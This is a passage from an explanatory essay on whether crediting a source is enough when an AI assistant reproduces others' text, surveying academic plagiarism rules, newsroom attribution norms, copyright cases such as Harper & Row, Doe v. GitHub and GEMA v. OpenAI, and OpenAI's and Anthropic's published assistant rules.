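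*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises the difficulty that an AI's contribution to a piece of research might draw on hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors, and the usual citation system may not be able to credit them all. Citing the model would tell readers about the tool, but it wouldn't help them find anybody's earlier work. If an answer owes a little to each of a thousand papers, readers may not benefit from knowing about any particular author. But if it follows one paper closely, citing only the model would hide a source that an ordinary citation could have named.

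*Plagiarism, Theft, and Truth* (2026) goes further and questions whether plagiarism with AI always wrongs another person. It proposes a model of academic integrity that doesn't depend on moral comparisons such as theft. This view is plausible when a student hands in an AI's blend of common knowledge, since the main problem there is that the student hasn't learned anything. It doesn't fit a paragraph that follows one identifiable article, because that article has an author who could be wronged.

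### What the research rules require

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service funds. HHS revised the misconduct regulations in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). Institutions had until January 1, 2026 to start following the new rule, according to *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

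The Code of Federal Regulations defines plagiarism as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. The definition excludes self-plagiarism (reuse of one's own earlier work) and disputes over credit between former collaborators. It doesn't mention AI or treat disclosure as a defence. Disclosing AI use might still help a researcher under the clause about copied sentences and paragraphs that mislead readers about the author's contribution, because readers who know that ChatGPT drafted a paragraph won't think the researcher composed it. But the definition also requires appropriate credit to the person whose ideas or words were used, and naming ChatGPT doesn't credit that person.

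Earp and colleagues write that most scholarly codes treat plagiarism as misconduct whether or not the copying was intentional. The federal rule is less strict. According to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, another law firm's guide, a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the new rule defines all three words for the first time. "Intentionally" means with the aim of carrying out the act, "knowingly" means with awareness of the act, and "recklessly" means with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

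The researcher in the Smith case didn't act intentionally or knowingly. Whether they were reckless depends on whether they knew that ChatGPT might reproduce someone's ideas, and whether they did anything about it. A researcher who uses the short statement that Earp and colleagues recommend, warning readers that the text may resemble published scholarship, has shown in writing that they knew about the risk. The statement does them no harm if they also made a reasonable search, but it could become evidence against them if they made no search at all.

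Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University and David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health, who have written about AI disclosure, published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2026. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) reports that they recommend definitions of misconduct explicitly include misconduct that a person commits when using generative AI. They think verbatim plagiarism is becoming less of a problem because AI tools rephrase so easily, so plagiarism of ideas matters more. Hosseini warns that people who don't do their own background research may not realise that the tool has plagiarised.

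The change would make it harder for a researcher to blame the software. It wouldn't by itself remove the requirement of intent, knowledge or recklessness, so someone who searched honestly and missed Smith would probably still be safe. That seems fair, given how severe the sanctions are. Northwestern's include retraction, loss of current funding, a ban on future grants, dismissal and the loss of a degree.

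Journ​al rules treat disclosing the use of AI and citing sources as separate duties, though people often confuse them. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers. Its *Authorship and AI tools* requires authors who use AI to write a manuscript, produce images or analyse data to disclose this in the paper. It also bars AI tools from being authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work. The human authors remain responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts an AI produced.

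The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, "including in text and images produced by the AI". People must make sure that all quoted material is appropriately attributed, with full citations. This is stricter than the federal rule. A researcher who has never checked the AI's paragraph against the literature isn't in a good position to assert that it contains no plagiarism, even if they have no reason to suspect any. Journals can also retract a paper without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

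The *AI Policy* of the academic publisher John Benjamins treats the improper attribution of sources as unethical whether or not the author used AI, and adds that "Statements or disclosures do not change this". So a researcher who declares that ChatGPT drafted a paragraph but leaves Smith's ideas in it uncredited has met the duty to disclose but not the duty to cite. A researcher who cites Smith but hides the use of ChatGPT has failed to disclose.

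*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding by BaHammam (2025) that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model. When readers learn that an author had AI help, they rate the manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The first figure doesn't show how many authors should have disclosed something, but the second suggests why they might prefer not to. Because disclosure disadvantages the author but benefits the research system as a whole, the article argues that it should be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* adds that some researchers now hide their AI use even more carefully because many academics regard undisclosed AI writing as close to plagiarism.

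Citing Smith carries less of a penalty. Scholars expect citations, and engaging with earlier work usually makes a paper look better. A researcher too embarrassed to mention ChatGPT might therefore still credit Smith if the assistant names her.

### What newsrooms add

Journalists have much less room for citations than scholars do, but they have similar reasons for naming sources. The Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, adopted in 2014, includes the rule "Never plagiarize. Always attribute." The Society also asks journalists to identify their sources clearly so that the public can judge how reliable those sources are. The code makes no exception for accidental copying, but the Society presents it as a guide and not a set of enforceable rules. Journalists in the US also don't need a licence that could be revoked, so in practice the employer decides how to respond to plagiarism.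 In 2014, for example, BuzzFeed fired the political writer Benny Johnson after it found 41 instances of sentences or phrases copied word for word from other sites.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to outlets around the world, has more detailed standards. Its reporters must write in their own words and can't pass off other people's work as their own, but they may repeat short background passages from a colleague's earlier AP story. A scholar who did that with a colleague's article would be in trouble, but AP readers rely on the agency more than on the individual reporter, so few of them would feel misled.

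The AP also distinguishes two reasons for crediting another news organisation. If the AP hasn't confirmed a fact itself, it names the outlet that reported it, so readers know whom they are trusting. If another outlet broke an important story, the AP credits that outlet even after its own reporters have confirmed the facts. Readers no longer need the outlet's name to judge whether the story is true, but the credit recognises who reported it first, much as a citation to Smith would. The New York Times has a similar custom for exclusives, which its integrity guidelines treat as a matter of courtesy and candour.

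A reporter who names another outlet is still limited in how much of its story they can use. The AP normally rewrites material from other newsrooms, including AP members that have given it the right to use their stories, unless it is openly passing on a member's story in full. Its reporters also have to make sure the information is credible. They can take facts and quotations from a press release, but they have to assess the material, add information from other sources and write the story in their own words, even though the company that issued the release would be happy to see it reprinted. These limits are meant to ensure that a news story contains some journalism by the people who publish it.

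The AP applied the same thinking to AI in August 2023 guidance that told staff to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. A reporter who gets an unfamiliar fact from an assistant therefore has to find out where it came from and check it, as they would with an anonymous tip. If the assistant names a newspaper, the reporter can read the original story and decide whether to credit it or confirm it independently. If it discloses only that the passage comes from existing work, the reporter has very little information for tracing the source.

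These norms would change the answer to the newsletter request from the start of the discussion. A scholar who reprinted the last three paragraphs of the essay would need to mark them as a quotation and name the essayist. An editor would want the same, and would probably also ask why the newsletter needed all three paragraphs when it could quote the best sentence, describe the rest and link to the magazine.

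### Forbes and Perplexity

A 2024 dispute showed how much it can matter where the credit appears and how much text accompanies it. That January, according to Friedmann, Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, announced that he intended to attribute every part of a generated answer. In June, Forbes published an exclusive for its subscribers about a secretive military drone project involving former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The next day, Perplexity repackaged the story and sent it to its own subscribers in a push notification. It also used the material in an AI-generated podcast and a video.

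Perplexity's article didn't mention Forbes in its text, but credited it with a small logo that linked to its story, alongside logos for sites that had merely summarised that story. John Paczkowski, a Forbes editor, complained publicly that Perplexity had taken most of the reporting and credited it where readers were unlikely to notice. Srinivas replied that the product was new and had rough edges, and agreed that the sources should be more prominent. Forbes's chief content officer, Randall Lane, still accused Perplexity of theft, and Forbes threatened legal action.

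If Perplexity had begun its article with "Forbes reports that", it would have credited Forbes with the exclusive and told readers which of the linked sites had done the reporting. That would have been much closer to what the AP does when it hasn't confirmed a story. But Perplexity would still have reproduced the substance of a subscriber-only story without adding any reporting, and its readers would have had less reason to pay for the original. Clearer attribution would therefore have resolved the complaint about credit, but not the one about how much Perplexity reused.

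Later events also suggest that publishers wanted more than credit. Perplexity made its source labels more prominent. In July 2024 it announced a programme to share advertising revenue with publishers when its answers cite their work, and Time, Fortune and Der Spiegel were among the first to join. In August 2025 it set aside $42.5 million to pay publishers as part of a new subscription service. Under arrangements like these, a citation also helps determine who gets paid.

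Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, and the Chicago Tribune and the New York Times sued it in December 2025. These lawsuits mainly claim copyright infringement, which doesn't depend on how prominently a company displays its sources.

Academia and journalism both expect writers to name their sources, but they differ in how much copying they allow and how they treat people who break the rules.

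| | Academic research | Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| What needs credit | Other people's words, and their ideas, processes and results unless these are common knowledge | Other people's words, facts the newsroom hasn't confirmed and, by custom, another outlet's exclusive |
| Whether intent matters | A US federal misconduct finding requires intent, knowledge or recklessness; a journal can retract a paper without any of these | The Society of Professional Journalists' code makes no exception for accidents; employers decide how much intent matters |
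| How much may be taken with credit | No fixed limit in the rules above; copied words need quotation marks and a citation | No fixed limit in the code; the AP normally expects reporters to rewrite the material and check that it is credible |
| Sanction | Retraction, loss of funding, dismissal or loss of a degree | Whatever the employer decides, up to dismissal |

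## The view that credit does not replace permission: copyright law

A copyright owner controls who may copy the work, so a credit line is no defence to a lawsuit like the ones against Perplexity. The credit may even help the owner in court, since it shows that the copier had the work and used it.

Credit is enough in one common situation, when the owner has asked for little else. A Creative Commons Attribution licence lets anyone reuse a work if they name the author, link to the licence and mention any changes. Many open-source software licences have a similar condition. The owner has still given permission, but in advance and on condition of credit. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about model railway software, a US appeals court held that ignoring such a condition can be copyright infringement as well as a breach of contract. So an assistant can often reproduce an openly licensed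 article if it gives the right credit, but the same credit wouldn't be enough for the magazine essay.

### Fair use and the newsletter

The main US exception is *fair use*, which permits some unlicensed copying. Congress listed four factors for courts to weigh in section 107 of the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
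3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Acknowledgement isn't on the list, but courts can consider other things, and some have treated credit as a sign of good faith. In *Weissmann v. Freeman* (1989), a professor of nuclear medicine had replaced a former assistant's name with his own on a paper she wrote, and the appeals court held this against him when it rejected his fair use defence. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court doubted whether good faith has any role in fair use. Naming the source might therefore help in a close case, or not at all.

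Copyright law doesn't always require permission. The rap group 2 Live Crew wanted to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and its manager offered to credit the songwriters and pay a fee. The publisher refused, and the group released the song anyway. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, and added that fair use needs no permission.

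Suppose the essay in the newsletter example has 3,000 words and its last three paragraphs have 400. The user wants to end the newsletter with those paragraphs without discussing them, so they would serve the same purpose there as in the magazine. That weighs against fair use, especially if subscribers pay. The user would have a much better case if they criticized the essayist's conclusion in the newsletter, because Congress listed criticism and comment as examples of fair use.

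The nature of the work helps the user in one respect, because the magazine has already published the essay, but courts protect literary writing more strongly than factual writing. The amount used is 400 words, about 13 percent of the essay, and the ending may well contain its main point. The market factor also looks bad for the user. Magazines sell reprint rights, so the user would get for free what others pay for, and some subscribers wouldn't bother with the original.

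Adding the essayist's name and the title would hardly change any of this. Credit doesn't give the paragraphs a new purpose or make the extract shorter, though a link might send some readers to the magazine, which bears slightly on the market factor. Fair use is hard to predict, and a judge might be more lenient with a small free newsletter than this suggests, but probably not because of the credit line.

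### The Ford memoirs

The Nation, a political magazine, lost a U.S. Supreme Court case over an article that quoted far less than 13 percent of a work and named that work in its headline. Former President Gerald Ford had sold the publisher Harper & Row the rights to his memoirs, *A Time to Heal*. According to the syllabus to *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, Time magazine then agreed to pay $25,000, half in advance, to print 7,500 words about Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon before the book came out. Shortly before Time's article was due, someone gave The Nation a copy of the unpublished manuscript, and an editor wrote a 2,250-word article from it.

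At least 300 to 400 of those words were verbatim quotes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Harper & Row Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises*. Justice William Brennan, who dissented, put the manuscript at 200,000 words, so 300 to 400 words would be at most about 0.2 percent of it. The Nation did not hide where the words came from. Its headline was "The Ford Memoirs -- Behind the Nixon Pardon", according to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1985) in *Harper & Row, Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises*. Time cancelled its article and refused to pay the other $12,500, and Harper & Row sued.

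The Court decided by six votes to three that this wasn't fair use, and counted all four factors against The Nation. The article was news, but the magazine had set out to beat Time to the story and take over a right that Harper & Row had sold. The memoirs were largely factual, and anyone may repeat facts, but The Nation had copied more of Ford's wording than it needed to report them. The magazine had also deprived Ford of control over when the public first saw his words. The quotes were a tiny part of the manuscript, but the Court thought they included the most powerful passages, and they made up about 13 percent of the article. Market harm was unusually easy to show because Time had cancelled a contract.

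Brennan thought the majority gave Ford too much control over information about a major historical event. That objection is serious when the words are a president's account of why he pardoned his predecessor. It is weaker for the newsletter, because nobody needs the essayist's exact paragraphs to report what the essay argues.

The newsletter user is in a better position than The Nation in one respect, because the essay is already in print and copying it wouldn't take away the right of first publication, which mattered a great deal to the Court. (Congress amended section 107 in 1992 to state that a work's unpublished status alone doesn't rule out fair use.) But the user would be copying about as many words as The Nation did, from a work about one sixty-seventh as long. *Harper & Row* is a good reason not to believe people who say that copying fewer than 300 words, or some other number, is always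 safe.

### Where credit is a condition

Many countries outside the US require anyone who quotes a work to acknowledge the source. Article 10 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, allows quotation from a work that the public can already lawfully read, if the quotation is compatible with fair practice and no longer than its purpose justifies. The quoter must mention the source, and the author's name if it appears there.

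Article 5(3)(d) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive lets member states permit quotation "for purposes such as criticism or review" on much the same terms. The quoter must indicate the source, including the author's name, unless this is impossible. In *Pelham* (2019), a dispute over a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track, the EU's Court of Justice added that a quotation must enter into a kind of dialogue with the work it comes from. Reprinting three paragraphs because they make a nice ending probably wouldn't meet that requirement.

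In the UK, section 30 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 originally covered criticism, review and news reporting. Since 2014 it has also covered quotation for other purposes. The work must already be available to the public, the use must be fair, the extract can't be longer than its purpose requires, and the quoter must give a "sufficient acknowledgement" unless that is impossible. The Act defines sufficient acknowledgement as identifying both the work, by its title or another description, and the author, unless the work was published anonymously.

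An assistant that tells its user only "this is from an existing essay" hasn't named the essayist. Under this definition, a British newsletter that quoted the essay with only that line would normally fail the condition, however short or fair the quotation was. A user who got the name from the assistant could meet at least that part of the test.

Naming the author still isn't enough. In 1999 the Sunday Telegraph published long extracts from a confidential note by Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats, about a meeting with Tony Blair. Readers could see whose note it was, but the Court of Appeal ruled against the newspaper in *Ashdown v Telegraph Group* (2001), partly because Ashdown was planning to publish his diaries and the extracts competed with them. The case closely resembles the Ford case, except that the UK statute mentions acknowledgement.

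The EU and UK rules both excuse missing credit when naming the author is impossible, but it isn't clear that this would cover an assistant that reproduces memorised text and can't identify the author. If an ordinary web search for one of the sentences would bring up the essay, a court could reasonably say that naming the essayist was possible and that nobody had tried. Not every exception requires credit. Parodists in the EU and the UK don't have to name their targets, which fits Posner's remark that the audience will recognise them anyway.

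### The right to be named

Credit can be a condition of being allowed to quote, but many legal systems also give authors a *moral right* to be named. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, authors can claim authorship of their work and object to distortions that would harm their reputation, even after they have sold the copyright. If the essayist had assigned the copyright to the magazine, the magazine could license the newsletter to print the paragraphs, but the essayist could still insist on a byline.

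The right to be named varies a lot. In France it never expires. In the UK, authors have to assert it, usually with a line at the front of a book. It also doesn't apply there when a newspaper, magazine or similar periodical publishes something written for such a publication. An essayist who wrote for a British magazine might therefore have no right to be named in a newsletter.

American writers have even less right to be credited. The US joined the Berne Convention in 1989, but the attribution right Congress created in 1990 covers only certain works of visual art, such as paintings and limited-edition prints. The Supreme Court also declined to find a right to credit in trademark law. *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) concerned a company that had copied an old television series whose copyright had lapsed, edited it and sold it as its own. The Court held that this didn't misrepresent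 the origin of the goods, because the company had made the videotapes itself.

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects *copyright management information*, meaning details such as the title, the author's name and the terms of use that accompany a copy of a work. A person violates the section by intentionally removing or altering these details, or by distributing copies knowing that somebody has removed them, if the person knows or should know that this will help or conceal infringement.

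Anonymous programmers relied on section 1202 when they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. They had published code under licences that usually required anyone who copied it to include the author's name and copyright notice, and they complained that Copilot sometimes reproduced such code without either. In 2024 the district judge dismissed the section 1202 claims because the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged identical copies (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024).

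The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to bring the case, and noted that their complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" output. But the court reasoned that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot generates a new work that never had the author's name on it, rather than removing the name from an existing copy.

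Someone who photocopies a page and cuts off the byline may have violated section 1202, but a model that produces the same page from memory without the byline hasn't removed anything. Yet the author goes uncredited in both cases, and later readers can't tell from either page who wrote it.

Joe Mullin welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. He describes section 1202 as a narrow provision that the programmers were trying to expand into a new source of liability. The statute's wording supports him, since "remove" does not normally mean "leave out". People who think authors deserve credit might reasonably reply that Congress should change the wording.

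The ruling doesn't make Copilot's copying lawful. The EFF (2025) pointed out while the appeal was pending that the programmers never claimed that the output infringed their copyright. Two claims for breach of contract also remain, and these seem to fit the complaint better, because the licences required credit. The court also didn't decide whether a company breaks section 1202 by removing authors' names while it prepares training data, because the programmers hadn't preserved that theory for the appeal.

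Other courts are hearing similar claims. The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who had brought a section 1202 claim over lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports its bid* (2026). In New York, a judge had let a claim for intentional removal against OpenAI go ahead in December 2025, as the lawyer Barry Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind that court.

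### Nine German songs

The clearest ruling so far on memorised text is *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which the Munich Regional Court decided on November 11, 2025. GEMA, a German music rights society, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. When users typed simple requests for the lyrics, ChatGPT reproduced them largely word for word, without searching the web.

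OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that users produce the output with their prompts. The court rejected both arguments. It thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the output to match them by coincidence, so the models must contain them in some form. It held that storing the lyrics this way is itself a reproduction under German law, and that the exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) didn't cover it. It also held that ChatGPT's answers infringed the songwriters' rights, and that OpenAI was responsible for those answers because it had chosen the training data and run the models, while the users had only asked a simple question.

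A notice would have been useless here, since the users had asked for the songs. And if the court is right that the model itself contains a copy, part of the infringement happens before there is any answer to put a label on. (Judges disagree about that. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court had held that an image model that doesn't store its training pictures isn't an "infringing copy" of them.)

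GEMA lost on one point, concerning credit. It had argued that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of their lyrics to them, but the court dismissed that part of the claim. The judgment wasn't final when the court delivered it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, helps explain why responsibility won't always be so easy to assign. They divide the making of an AI system into eight stages, from collecting data to generating an answer, and show that companies and users make choices at several of them that can affect who is liable. In the US, for example, a developer's liability for what its users do can depend on the prompts they write. The Munich users typed ordinary questions, but someone who pastes in half an article and spends an hour getting a model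 to continue it has contributed much more, and a court might well treat that person differently.

### A singer, some dolphins and Gemini

Retrieved text has now reached the EU's highest court. A Hungarian company, Like Company, runs a free website about Lake Balaton that makes its money from advertising. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts, the site reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, and named the website in the question. Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article. (A pool that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

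Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, which is separate from copyright. The EU gave publishers this right in 2019 over online services' use of their publications. It lasts two years and doesn't cover links or very short extracts. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice how the right applies to chatbots.

In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, before it decided *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, to adopt a ruling that would leave chatbots free to repeat the facts in news stories. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), two factors matter in judging whether the chatbot has unlawfully reproduced an article: whether it obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's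 form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

Neither depends on whether the answer names the publisher. In the dolphin example there was no deception about the source, since the user had supplied it. The second test is about substitution, and an answer that begins "According to balatonkornyeke.hu" could substitute for the article as well as one that doesn't. Changing the words doesn't guarantee that an answer passes, because Szpunar thinks a paraphrase can still follow an article's way of telling the story too closely. Rijo adds that the dolphin summary probably passes the test, which makes some sense, as much of it was invented.

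Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if this kind of reuse is inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. That would give companies a reason to build in safeguards instead of relying on a warning to users. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them.

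Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. If they can't, a right to refuse permission may not bring them much money. This suggests that permission is worth less to a small website than to a large newspaper, though it doesn't mean credit would serve publishers better. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation.

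### New York and the other American cases

The largest American dispute over AI output is still undecided. Authors, newspapers and other publishers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling their cases together. The New York Times attached to its original complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles, and OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used contrived prompts to get them. Sookman reports that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the digital publisher Ziff Davis to pursue a claim that OpenAI's answers infringe copyright, without deciding whether they do.

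According to Sookman, the judge also ruled that ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask bots to stay away, doesn't count as bypassing a technical lock under US law. American publishers may need something stronger, such as a paywall.

Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft has since asked the court to rule that training AI on books and news articles is fair use. The combined suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

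Some rulings about training also bear on output. In June 2025 two California judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained their models, but the authors in those cases hadn't shown that the models gave users substantial copies. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup noted that the authors hadn't alleged any infringing output, and said it would be a different case if they had. In the Meta case, the company's expert used prompts designed to extract text and got no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, and the authors' expert agreed that the model couldn't reproduce any significant percentage of them. The rulings therefore give little support to a company whose assistant reproduces three paragraphs of an essay.

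In September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court reached the opposite conclusion, holding that ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, hadn't made fair use of its competitor Westlaw's case summaries when it used them to train a search tool. ROSS showed its users judges' opinions, not Westlaw's summaries, so it had no copied passage to credit. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect other courts to consider its reasoning soon.

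### Legal isn't the same as decent

Someone could accept all of this and still think it settles little about how an assistant ought to behave. Copyright law is a compromise about money and control. Legislators set many of its limits for practical reasons or because an industry lobbied for them, so there is no particular reason to expect those limits to match the limits of decent behaviour.

Lawful copying can wrong an author. A scientist who writes a report as part of a US government job gets no American copyright in it, so anyone in the country can reprint it without infringing, but anyone who puts their own name on it still takes credit for the scientist's work. Smith is in a similar position, because copyright doesn't cover her argument. If the programmers' contract claims fail, it may be legal for Copilot to leave their names off short pieces of code, but that wouldn't make it considerate.

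Unlawful copying, on the other hand, is often harmless. In *Infringement Nation* (2007), the law professor John Tehranian imagined another law professor who, on an ordinary day, quotes other people's messages in email replies, doodles a famous building and sings "Happy Birthday" in a restaurant. Tehranian counted 83 infringements, with potential damages of up to $12.45 million. The example is deliberately extreme, and fair use would probably excuse some of the copying, but few people would say the professor had behaved badly.

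A German parent who asks ChatGPT for the words of Zuckowski's birthday song, to sing at a child's party, is doing something similar. This seems to hurt no one, and Zuckowski might be delighted. But OpenAI, unlike the parent, supplies the words to everyone who asks, as part of a business, while other services pay for the right to display lyrics. Requests that are harmless individually can add up to a real loss for songwriters.

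There is also a moral argument for requiring permission that doesn't depend on the details of copyright law. If copiers may go ahead whenever they judge that no harm will result, they are judging a question in which they have an interest. A company whose users want their requests granted, for example, is not very impartial. Asking the owner avoids this problem, but only when there is an owner to ask. Suppose a local history society wants to copy a page from a 1950s pamphlet whose publisher closed decades ago and whose author nobody can trace. Refusing to copy it wouldn't benefit anyone. The best the society can do is reprint the page and name the author, and that seems to be all decency requires, whatever the law requires.

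An assistant can't easily tell these situations apart. It may not know whether the pamphlet's author has heirs, how many readers the newsletter has, or whether the magazine would have said yes. A person can often find out by emailing the publisher. A company whose model answers the same kind of request millions of times has to choose a general rule in advance, and the risk of being sued gives it a reason to choose a cautious one.

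## The view that an assistant should decline: the AI companies' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen cautious rules for their assistants and published much of the wording. Both want the assistant to refuse some requests for other people's text even when the user knows whose text it is, so disclosing the source isn't enough to make the assistant comply. The companies differ over how much text the assistant may reproduce and whether it should believe what users tell it.

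### OpenAI's rule on creators

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. It ranks instructions by authority. Users can override the weakest defaults, the developer of an app can override its users, and OpenAI can override developers. Above all of these are root-level rules, which no message in a conversation can change. In the October 2025 version, they included rules against giving instructions for weapons and producing sexual content about children, as well as a rule called "Respect creators and their rights".

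Under OpenAI's one-sentence rule, the assistant had to respect people who make creative work and their legal rights in it, while trying to help the user. OpenAI added two examples. In one, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still in copyright, and the assistant declines to give them in full but offers to analyse the song's themes. In the other, a user sends a link to a 2020 news article, and the assistant replies that it can't bypass paywalls and asks what the user wants to know.

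The phrase "full lyrics" suggests that a line or two might be acceptable, but OpenAI gave no limit. The paywall example is about avoiding payment, so it doesn't settle how to treat an article that anyone can open. Neither example mentions credit. In the lyrics example, the user has already named the song and the artist, so a credit line would add no information, and OpenAI still counts the full lyrics as a violation.

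The assistant clearly should refuse the newsletter request if it would have to get past the magazine's paywall. If the essay is free to read, or the model has memorised it, the examples don't settle whether it should refuse, because three paragraphs are much more than a line but much less than the whole essay. Since reprinting them without comment probably isn't fair use, a model trying to follow the rule would have good reason to decline.

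OpenAI was far more permissive about supplied text. Another root-level rule required the assistant to translate, paraphrase, summarise or format what the user had pasted in, even if it would normally have to withhold the result as "restricted content". The rule on creators was listed under restricted content, so a user who pasted in a song could apparently have it translated. The assistant also had to assume that users had the rights to whatever they supplied. OpenAI argued that someone who already has a text gains little from a reworked version, that its terms of use forbid users from violating other people's rights, and that the model often lacks the context to judge.

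This permission covered only text in the user's own input. The assistant couldn't fill in missing parts, and a title or link didn't count as supplying the text. A user who pasted in the essay could therefore have its closing paragraphs formatted for the newsletter, but the permission didn't apply if the user gave only the page's address. OpenAI also treated a translation of disallowed content as equivalent to the original, so the assistant could provide a French version of lyrics the user had pasted, but not of lyrics from its own memory.

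The reasoning works better for dangerous information than for copying. A person who already has a recipe for a poison learns little from a tidier version. But the newsletter's subscribers get the same three paragraphs whether the user pasted in the essay or the assistant found it, and the essayist may lose just as many readers. The difference is who took the text from the magazine, and when the user did, OpenAI left responsibility with the user, as with a person who uses a photocopier.

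OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new text organises its guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older text and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI had changed its account of what the root level is for, putting more emphasis on violations of the law and exposure of private information. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake. The emphasis on the law would also protect the magazine's copyright but do nothing for Smith, because copyright doesn't cover Smith's uncredited argument.

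### Honesty and harm in Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution's short list of things Claude must never do doesn't include reproducing copyrighted text. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

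The constitution treats Claude's honesty and the harm its help may cause as separate questions, though arguments about disclosure often combine them. Its honesty principles govern Claude's own sincere assertions. Claude shouldn't lie or create a false impression by other means, such as a misleading choice of true statements. When helping with something may hurt other people, Claude should weigh the harms against the benefits. The factors include how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked, and for harm it causes directly rather than through someone else's free choice.

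The honesty principles don't give Claude a reason to refuse in the newsletter example. If the user asks for the essay's ending and Claude provides it, nobody in the conversation has a false belief about where it came from. If the user asks for a new ending and Claude knowingly passes off the essay's as its own, that is dishonest, but Claude could fix it by adding "this is from an existing essay." This reasoning is close to the view that telling the user is enough, but it answers only half of the question in the constitution.

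The other half concerns the essayist and the magazine. One newsletter with 400 borrowed words does limited damage, and the user would send it out. But Claude would make the copy, and the user has told it that the copy is for publication. Claude bears more of the responsibility when the user never asked for existing text. If it noticed the match, it could also avoid the problem by writing a different ending, without leaving the user worse off.

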